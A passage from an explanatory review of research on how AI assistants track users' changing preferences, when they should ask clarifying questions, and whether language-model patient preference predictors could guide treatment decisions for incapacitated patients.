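The benchmark built on these labels has 250 invented users and 25,006 conversation turns. Dey and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model wrote its own reply and a jury of language models identified its main strategy. In the other, the model picked one of four ready-made replies, two of which were acceptable. The table gives the average strategy calibration in these tests and in two variations.

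| What the model had to do | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Pick one of four replies | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Write a reply, knowing the state of each preference | 82.5% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| Write a reply, knowing which strategy to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

When writing freely, the models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies where that preference was uncertain and 52% where it had been revised. GPT-5.4 did best, with acceptable replies in 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones, and Qwen3-8B did worst, with 22% and 24%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.6, so these percentages may not describe current assistants.

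The models seldom write replies that confirm or hedge, but the last row of the table shows that they can, so inability doesn't explain the gap. In PairPref, models similarly picked the right ready-made reply but then wrote a different kind themselves.

The second row probably overstates how well the models recognize a fitting strategy. A turn stayed in the benchmark only if a Claude model playing the user ranked both acceptable replies above both bad ones. If it didn't, the researchers generated new replies up to six times, then dropped the turn if they still failed. This process removes the replies that are hardest to tell apart. A model could also reject a bad reply for another flaw, such as its tone, without judging whether this was the time to ask.

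The models' internal activations give better evidence that they register the user's uncertainty. In the four open models, simple classifiers were 80.5% accurate at using these activations to classify a preference as established, uncertain or revised, against 33.3% for guessing. But when Dey and colleagues removed or amplified this signal, the models' choice of strategy barely changed, so the signal seems to have little influence on the reply.

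### Why prompting did little and training did more

Three of the five prompting methods in the study made the models slightly more cautious, whatever the state of the preference. Defining the strategies, asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving worked examples each raised strategy calibration by about 3 to 5 points for uncertain and revised preferences, but lowered it by 1 to 3 points for established ones. Telling the model the state of each preference changed the results by less than a point (third row of the table).

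The fifth method generated five replies and kept the one with the best combined score for strategy, quality and acceptability to a simulated user. It also gained less than a point. This is surprising because if each reply had an independent 37% chance of being acceptable when the user's preference was uncertain, at least one of the five would be acceptable 90% of the time. The model therefore probably used much the same strategy in all five, so generating more replies wouldn't reveal that it should have asked.

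None of these methods had the model choose a strategy in one call and write the reply in another. Separating the two steps seems worth trying, since Jang and colleagues reduced over-personalization this way, and the models in Meta's study followed a supplied strategy 95% of the time.

Training helped more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies for their strategy, their quality and their acceptability to a simulated user, raised the four open models' average strategy calibration from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward for the strategy that the activations pointed to as the model began its reply:

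$$r_{\text{link}} = -\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \text{Pref}(s)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activations over the first eight tokens, and $P(\cdot \mid h)$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to each strategy based on $h$. $\text{Pref}(s)$ is the distribution of the annotators' choices for state $s$, from the first table. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match, so the reward is highest when the classifier's probabilities match the annotators' distribution.

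With this reward, average strategy calibration rose to 65.5%, and the share of replies that simulated users accepted rose from 43.5% to 48.0%. The improvement also carried over better to the benchmark's users, none of whom appeared in training. But the training conversations came from the same kind of script as the benchmark, so the result is mainly evidence about new users rather than new kinds of situation.

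### How the score treats needless questions

Ruth would soon stop using an assistant that confirmed every preference before acting, for example by asking every morning whether she was still a vegetarian. Yet that assistant would score 0% on established preferences and 100% on uncertain and revised ones, averaging 66.7% over the three states. Seven of the eight models scored lower than this, and GPT-5.4 scored 73%.

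The trained models' 65.5% could therefore come from learning when to ask or from simply asking more often. Separate scores for the three states would show which. About 77% of the benchmark's turns involve an uncertain or revised preference, which is probably far more than in everyday use, so a developer who tuned an assistant to this mix could easily make it ask too often.

Replies that mix strategies are also hard to score. An assistant might show Ruth the cheapest train and add, "Or would you rather not change this time?" In 91% of the replies about uncertain preferences, assistants acted on the old preference at least in part, often while also asking a question or hedging. Dey and colleagues score each reply by its dominant strategy, and they checked how much this choice matters.

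| Reply counts as acceptable if | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every strategy in it is acceptable | 38% | 3% | 5% |
| Its dominant strategy is acceptable | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Any strategy in it is acceptable | 90% | 48% | 55% |

The models did much worse with uncertain and revised preferences under all three rules, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the jury handles mixed replies. The most generous rule may be too generous, because people often ignore a question that comes with a long answer. In a user study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only 1 of 10 participants directly answered clarifying questions in the middle or at the end of an assistant's answers. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

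### Labels from scripted conversations

The state of each preference comes from a script. A language model plans 10 to 14 conversations for each invented user, including when a preference will change. The same model then plays the user. A preference counts as uncertain if the user has only hinted at it. It counts as revised from when the script changes it until the user states the new preference.

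The label can reflect information the assistant doesn't have. One invented user, an alumni officer, always books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says they might spend more but haven't decided. The script then changes her preference to four stars, and in the next conversation she asks for a checklist and a timeline without mentioning hotels. The label is "revised", although the assistant knows only that she was undecided.

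The label does little harm in this case, because every strategy that is acceptable for an uncertain preference is also acceptable for a revised one. It would do more harm if a user gave no hint, which the scripts allow, because the old preference would still look established and the benchmark would mark the assistant wrong for acting on it. Such cases are probably a minority, since annotators who judged the state from the conversations alone agreed well with the labels (0.76 out of 1, corrected for chance). When they picked the best of the four replies, they chose an acceptable one 92% of the time.

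### Questions that stated preferences can't settle

An assistant can have a complete and up-to-date list of what someone likes and still not know which of two options they would prefer. Suppose Ruth ranks four features of a train journey from best to worst: a direct train, a window seat, a quiet coach and free coffee. The assistant can't tell from this ranking whether she would prefer a direct train with free coffee or a window seat in a quiet coach, because the first option combines her favourite feature with her least favourite.

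In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang gave questions like this to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Bundle A is clearly better than bundle B if each item in B can be paired with its own item in A that the person likes at least as much. When one bundle was clearly better, the models nearly always chose it. When neither was, the correct answer was "can't decide", which they gave only 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of ranking.

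In almost all the other cases, the models picked the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even over more than 20 items that were only slightly less liked. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption, and counting the replies that did as correct raised no model's score above 23%. The question's format didn't explain this. When Hosseini and colleagues described a person's favourite dishes in plain English, the two models they retested still answered "can't decide" at most 2% of the time. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

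Choosing the bundle with the favourite item is a reasonable guess, and an assistant sometimes has to guess. But Ruth can correct a guess only if she knows it is a guess. An assistant that knows she ranks low fares above comfort might book the cheap train to Vienna as if that followed from the ranking. The ranking doesn't determine whether €86 is too much to pay to spare her father two changes of train.

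An explicit option to say "there is not enough information to decide" helped with some tasks but made results worse on others. In one task, the models read 150 comparisons between pairs of items and had to work out which of two other items the person preferred. A chain of nine comparisons gave the answer to some questions, while for others no chain linked the two items.

| Model | No answer exists: without option | No answer exists: with option | Answer exists: without option | Answer exists: with option |
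|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no downside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never labeled a question unanswerable without the option, but with it, the model labeled most of the answerable questions that way. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b had excellent results on the unanswerable questions mainly because they stopped too early on all of them. With the option, all four models would have scored 100% on a test of only unanswerable questions. Testing whether a model recognizes missing information therefore also requires answerable questions of similar difficulty.

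### What asking costs

*LHAW* (2026) flags three kinds of over-asking: repeating a question, asking about something the user has already said, and asking many questions for little improvement. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, build such costs into a single score for the whole conversation:

$$R = U - C - P$$

$U$ is 1 if the assistant works out what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. $C$ is a penalty for the text the assistant produces, and $P$ adds penalties for problems such as redundant or irrelevant questions. Two models with similar success rates can get very different scores. K2-Think V2 found the intended meaning 74% of the time and scored −4.24, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 73% of the time and scored 0.61.

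K2-Think V2 took about four turns per conversation and DeepSeek V4 Flash took about one, but this explains only part of the difference in cost. Cost depends on the number of tokens, and K2-Think V2's cost per turn was about 12 times as high, so its score mostly reflects how much text it produced. A tester who cares about the user's time should count the questions and measure how long they take to answer.

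An assistant doesn't need to ask a question if it can find the answer itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates facts to look up from choices only the user can make. The assistant should check a station's website to find out whether there are lifts, instead of asking Ruth, but only she can decide whether a direct train is worth €86. *Vision* (2026) adds that the question should depend on why the assistant is unsure. If it is relying on what most people want, it could ask Ruth about her general preference. If it knows her preference but not her circumstances, it could ask whether her father can manage stairs.

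How often an assistant should ask is itself a preference, and it can vary by situation. The same person may want the assistant to act freely at work but check before it messages the family. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four simulated users 14 preferences of this kind, such as how much the assistant should do without approval. Without any memory of the user, four models chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than the 45.2% expected from guessing. The best memory system raised this to 59.2%.

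The models included GPT-5.6-Sol, which is newer than any in Meta's study. When told the right setting, the models almost always selected it but didn't always follow it. When a setting called for asking questions to gather information, they mostly asked too little and made assumptions about the missing facts. So models still seem to act too soon.

Even useful questions can make people check an assistant's recommendations less carefully, an effect that no score for the conversation captures. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent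 less time reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

Better-fitting recommendations may explain part of that difference. Without questions, the assistant chose between the options at random, which gave people more reason to ask for changes. Stronger evidence comes from the people who had answered questions. They pointed out 23% of the errors in parts of the recommendation that a question had covered, and 37% of the errors elsewhere. If the assistant asks Ruth whether she would pay more for a direct train, she may be less likely to notice that the train it recommends arrives after the reception at her father's hotel has closed.

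## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot be asked

If an assistant books the wrong train, Ruth can complain, and the complaint becomes part of her history. Suppose that a year after Vienna her father has a severe stroke and falls into a coma. He left no written instructions, and the doctors ask Ruth whether he would want them to restart his heart if it stopped. Like the assistant, she has to predict what someone would want in a situation their history doesn't cover. But she can't ask him first, and he may never be able to tell her that she guessed wrong.

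The usual standard for such decisions is substituted judgment, in which a surrogate, typically a close relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that about a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make key decisions when they come up. Many of them have no advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person would want, and existing directives are often too vague to help.

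### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies. In these studies, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations where they could no longer decide, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and having already discussed treatment with the patient did not improve accuracy.

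To judge that 68%, we need to compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A 2013 study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports enough detail to do this. It had 200 pairs and four choices involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the figures below are calculated from the reported results.

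| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| tPA or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Surrogates averaged 76.5% accuracy, but predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been more accurate in all four scenarios. However, the most common answer was known only after patients had responded.

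Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on existing opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule that used no information about the individual. However, the scenarios were probably easier than average, and some gave no probabilities, so the researchers had to classify the prognosis as good or bad from the wording.

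### Why the tests use imagined illness

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can check these predictions directly. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient can't be asked now. Patients who recover can comment on the decision later, but the illness may have changed what they want, and some patients die without being able to comment at all.

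Researchers can't ask these patients what they want, so they ask people who can still make decisions to imagine that they can't. These studies don't show whether people would feel the same way about a coma once they were facing one, or how well a surrogate, such as a relative, would predict their wishes in a hospital. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief make surrogates less accurate in real cases than when filling in a questionnaire.

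Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity as a partial remedy. A tester could recruit patients before an operation that often causes several days of confusion, predict their choices from older data, and compare the predictions with what the patients say just before the operation and after they recover. That would be a better test than a questionnaire completed at home, but the people who recover may differ from those who don't.

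### Two kinds of predictor

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler examined whether a patient preference predictor was feasible. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then predict an incapacitated patient's choice from the choices of similar people. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler envisaged three uses for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, serve as a default unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling reasons can override.

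The personalized version comes from Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose fine-tuning a language model on material about one patient, which could include:

- emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions
- the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices from experiments that force trade-offs, such as a longer life against fewer limitations
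- relatives' answers about what the patient would want

Developers could also start from a model trained on population data. The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made, and how certain they would be.

A tester should report results for these sources separately, because an answer Ruth's father gave about ventilators is much closer to a question about resuscitation than his emails about the garden are.

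### What the tests have found

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a prototype of their design. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Its three models predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a personalized one added richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right for 70.6% of participants whose answers it hadn't seen.

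The demographic model also beat the partners, so beating them doesn't require much knowledge of the individual. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found that 63.3% of a smaller sample of 667 people from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 63% of the time, roughly seven points below the best model.

The comparison with partners also depends on how researchers count people who say they don't know, and a fair test would let the model abstain too. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27.3% were wrong about their partner's wishes on resuscitation, and others chose "I have no idea." About 10% chose that option on a separate question about life-prolonging treatment. If the share was the same for resuscitation, partners were right about 62% of the time overall but 70% of the time when they made a prediction, which is close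 to the best model's accuracy.

The Swiss models also predicted answers to a question they had been trained on, so they were tested on new people but not on a new situation. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues came slightly closer to testing new situations. They used real answers from people with a history of cancer to create 50 synthetic patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

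Every question in that study involved the same four features: expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost, so a model could do well by learning how people generally trade these off. In a later conference abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group describes the earlier preference data as homogeneous and says it is still unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

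*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. It tested predictions of which patient a particular person would choose to receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained information that the language models didn't use. The network's task was easier than predicting choices for Ruth's father, though, because the new cases had the same structure as the examples.

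### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose 80% of men like Ruth's father would refuse resuscitation, and a model predicts that he would too. Even if the prediction is correct, it seems to have little to do with him. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, connects this worry with a problem in law, where many people think it wrong to hold someone liable only because most members of a group they belong to are guilty.

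The personalized predictor is partly a response to this objection, since it would use the patient's own words and choices. Earp and colleagues also doubt that a predictor needs to understand someone's reasons. If a grandfather doesn't want treatment in a certain kind of coma, knowing this helps his family respect his wishes even if nobody knows why. A language model can also produce reasons for people to check. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who was unable to communicate after a stroke.

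That reply is only partly convincing, because a model can cite the email without relying on it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), clinical language models acknowledged patients' stated values in every trial but changed their recommendations only modestly in response. A tester should therefore remove the email, or replace it with one expressing the opposite view, and check whether the prediction changes by a sensible amount. The tester should also report results separately for people who disagree with their group.

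*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence, the family could use it without a personalized predictor, and if they don't, the predictor has no basis for a prediction. This argument doesn't account for evidence that is relevant but scattered, such as twenty remarks about independence over ten years, which a program might combine better than a grieving daughter could. Testing this would require giving relatives the same records and separating the cases where the answer is explicit in the records from those where it has to be inferred.

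Funer and Hempeler argue that a prediction, however accurate, is not an expression of the patient's will. A person who writes an advance directive makes a decision, whereas a predictor only gives evidence of what they might have decided. They conclude that predictors may help when there is no directive, but that helping more people to write one deserves at least as much effort. Earp and colleagues agree that an ideal directive would be better, but note that decades of campaigns to promote directives have led to limited uptake. Evaluators should therefore focus on patients without usable instructions. They should also ask participants whether they would want a predictor used for them and, if so, with which data.

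Earp and colleagues want the predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently out of fear. For example, someone with a phobia of needles might refuse a drip that they would otherwise want. But the test Earp and colleagues propose compares predictions with stated preferences, so recommending the drip to someone who says no would count as an error, even though the predictor did what its designers intended. Testers would need to ask participants both what they would choose and whether they would want others to overrule that choice, and decide before the test which answer counts.

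### Preferences that change with illness

Ruth's father might have said at 60 that he would rather die than depend on a wheelchair, but felt differently at 75 when he needed one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time and across changes in health, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

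As a rough illustration, suppose that 30% of people reverse their answer to a yes-or-no question after they fall ill. A predictor that matched everyone's earlier answer would correctly predict 70% of the later ones. A predictor that matched only 70% of the earlier answers would correctly predict 58% of the later ones (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), if its errors were unrelated to who changed their mind.

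*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* replies that this problem affects every prediction, including those by relatives. That is true, and it is a good reason to compare predictors with relatives instead of demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that the problem affects both equally. Ruth saw her father adapt after his hip operation, while a model trained on his old emails might reflect only what he wanted when he was younger. A model could also have more recent information than a relative, for example if it used last month's messages while a distant relative relied on memories from years ago.

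A tester could check whether predictions hold up after a serious change in health by recording people's answers while they are well, making the predictions, and asking the same people again after the change. Some people change their answers within weeks without falling ill, so the test also needs a comparison group whose health stayed the same. The predictor should use only data from before the change, since that is all it would have in an emergency.

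People can give different answers without having changed their preferences, because they may want treatment in one situation and not in another. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, yet 63.3% wanted resuscitation in their current health. Meier and colleagues mention this combination as a possible inconsistency that could confuse surrogates, but the answers are compatible because they concern different situations. A test therefore has to specify the patient's condition and the chance of recovery.

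### False certainty for families and doctors

One criticism that Earp and colleagues discuss is that relatives could feel obliged to follow a predictor's seemingly direct answer to a painful question, or feel that they must now prove the prediction wrong. They reply that using the predictor should be optional, that families should receive counselling about what its output means, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. Relatives also seem to want this control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) sum up relatives' view as "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used."

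People can be too sure of a relative's wishes even without a computer's prediction. About 82% of Meier and colleagues' respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, yet on average they got only 1.9 of three treatment questions right. Those who felt surer did somewhat better. A predictor could help by making an overconfident relative reconsider, but it could also do harm by making a relative abandon a correct judgment.

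The predictor could also make a family more certain without giving them much new information. Suppose Ruth is right 68% of the time, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 83% of the time. But if both are mostly guessing what people in general would want, they will tend to make the same errors, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami et al., 2019) notes that surrogates may rely on a background they share with the patient instead of knowledge specific to the patient. A tester should therefore report how often the surrogate and predictor match the patient's answer when they agree, rather than assume that agreement makes them more accurate.

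The predictor's accuracy alone also can't show whether families make better decisions with it. Testers could ask relatives to predict a living person's answers to hypothetical questions, with and without the predictor's help, and deliberately include some wrong predictions. They could then count how many correct judgments the relatives abandoned and how many mistakes they fixed. Doctors should take the same test, because a family may hear the prediction only through them. In a hospital, many of these mistakes would never be recorded, such as if Ruth let her father die because of a wrong prediction that he would have wanted it.
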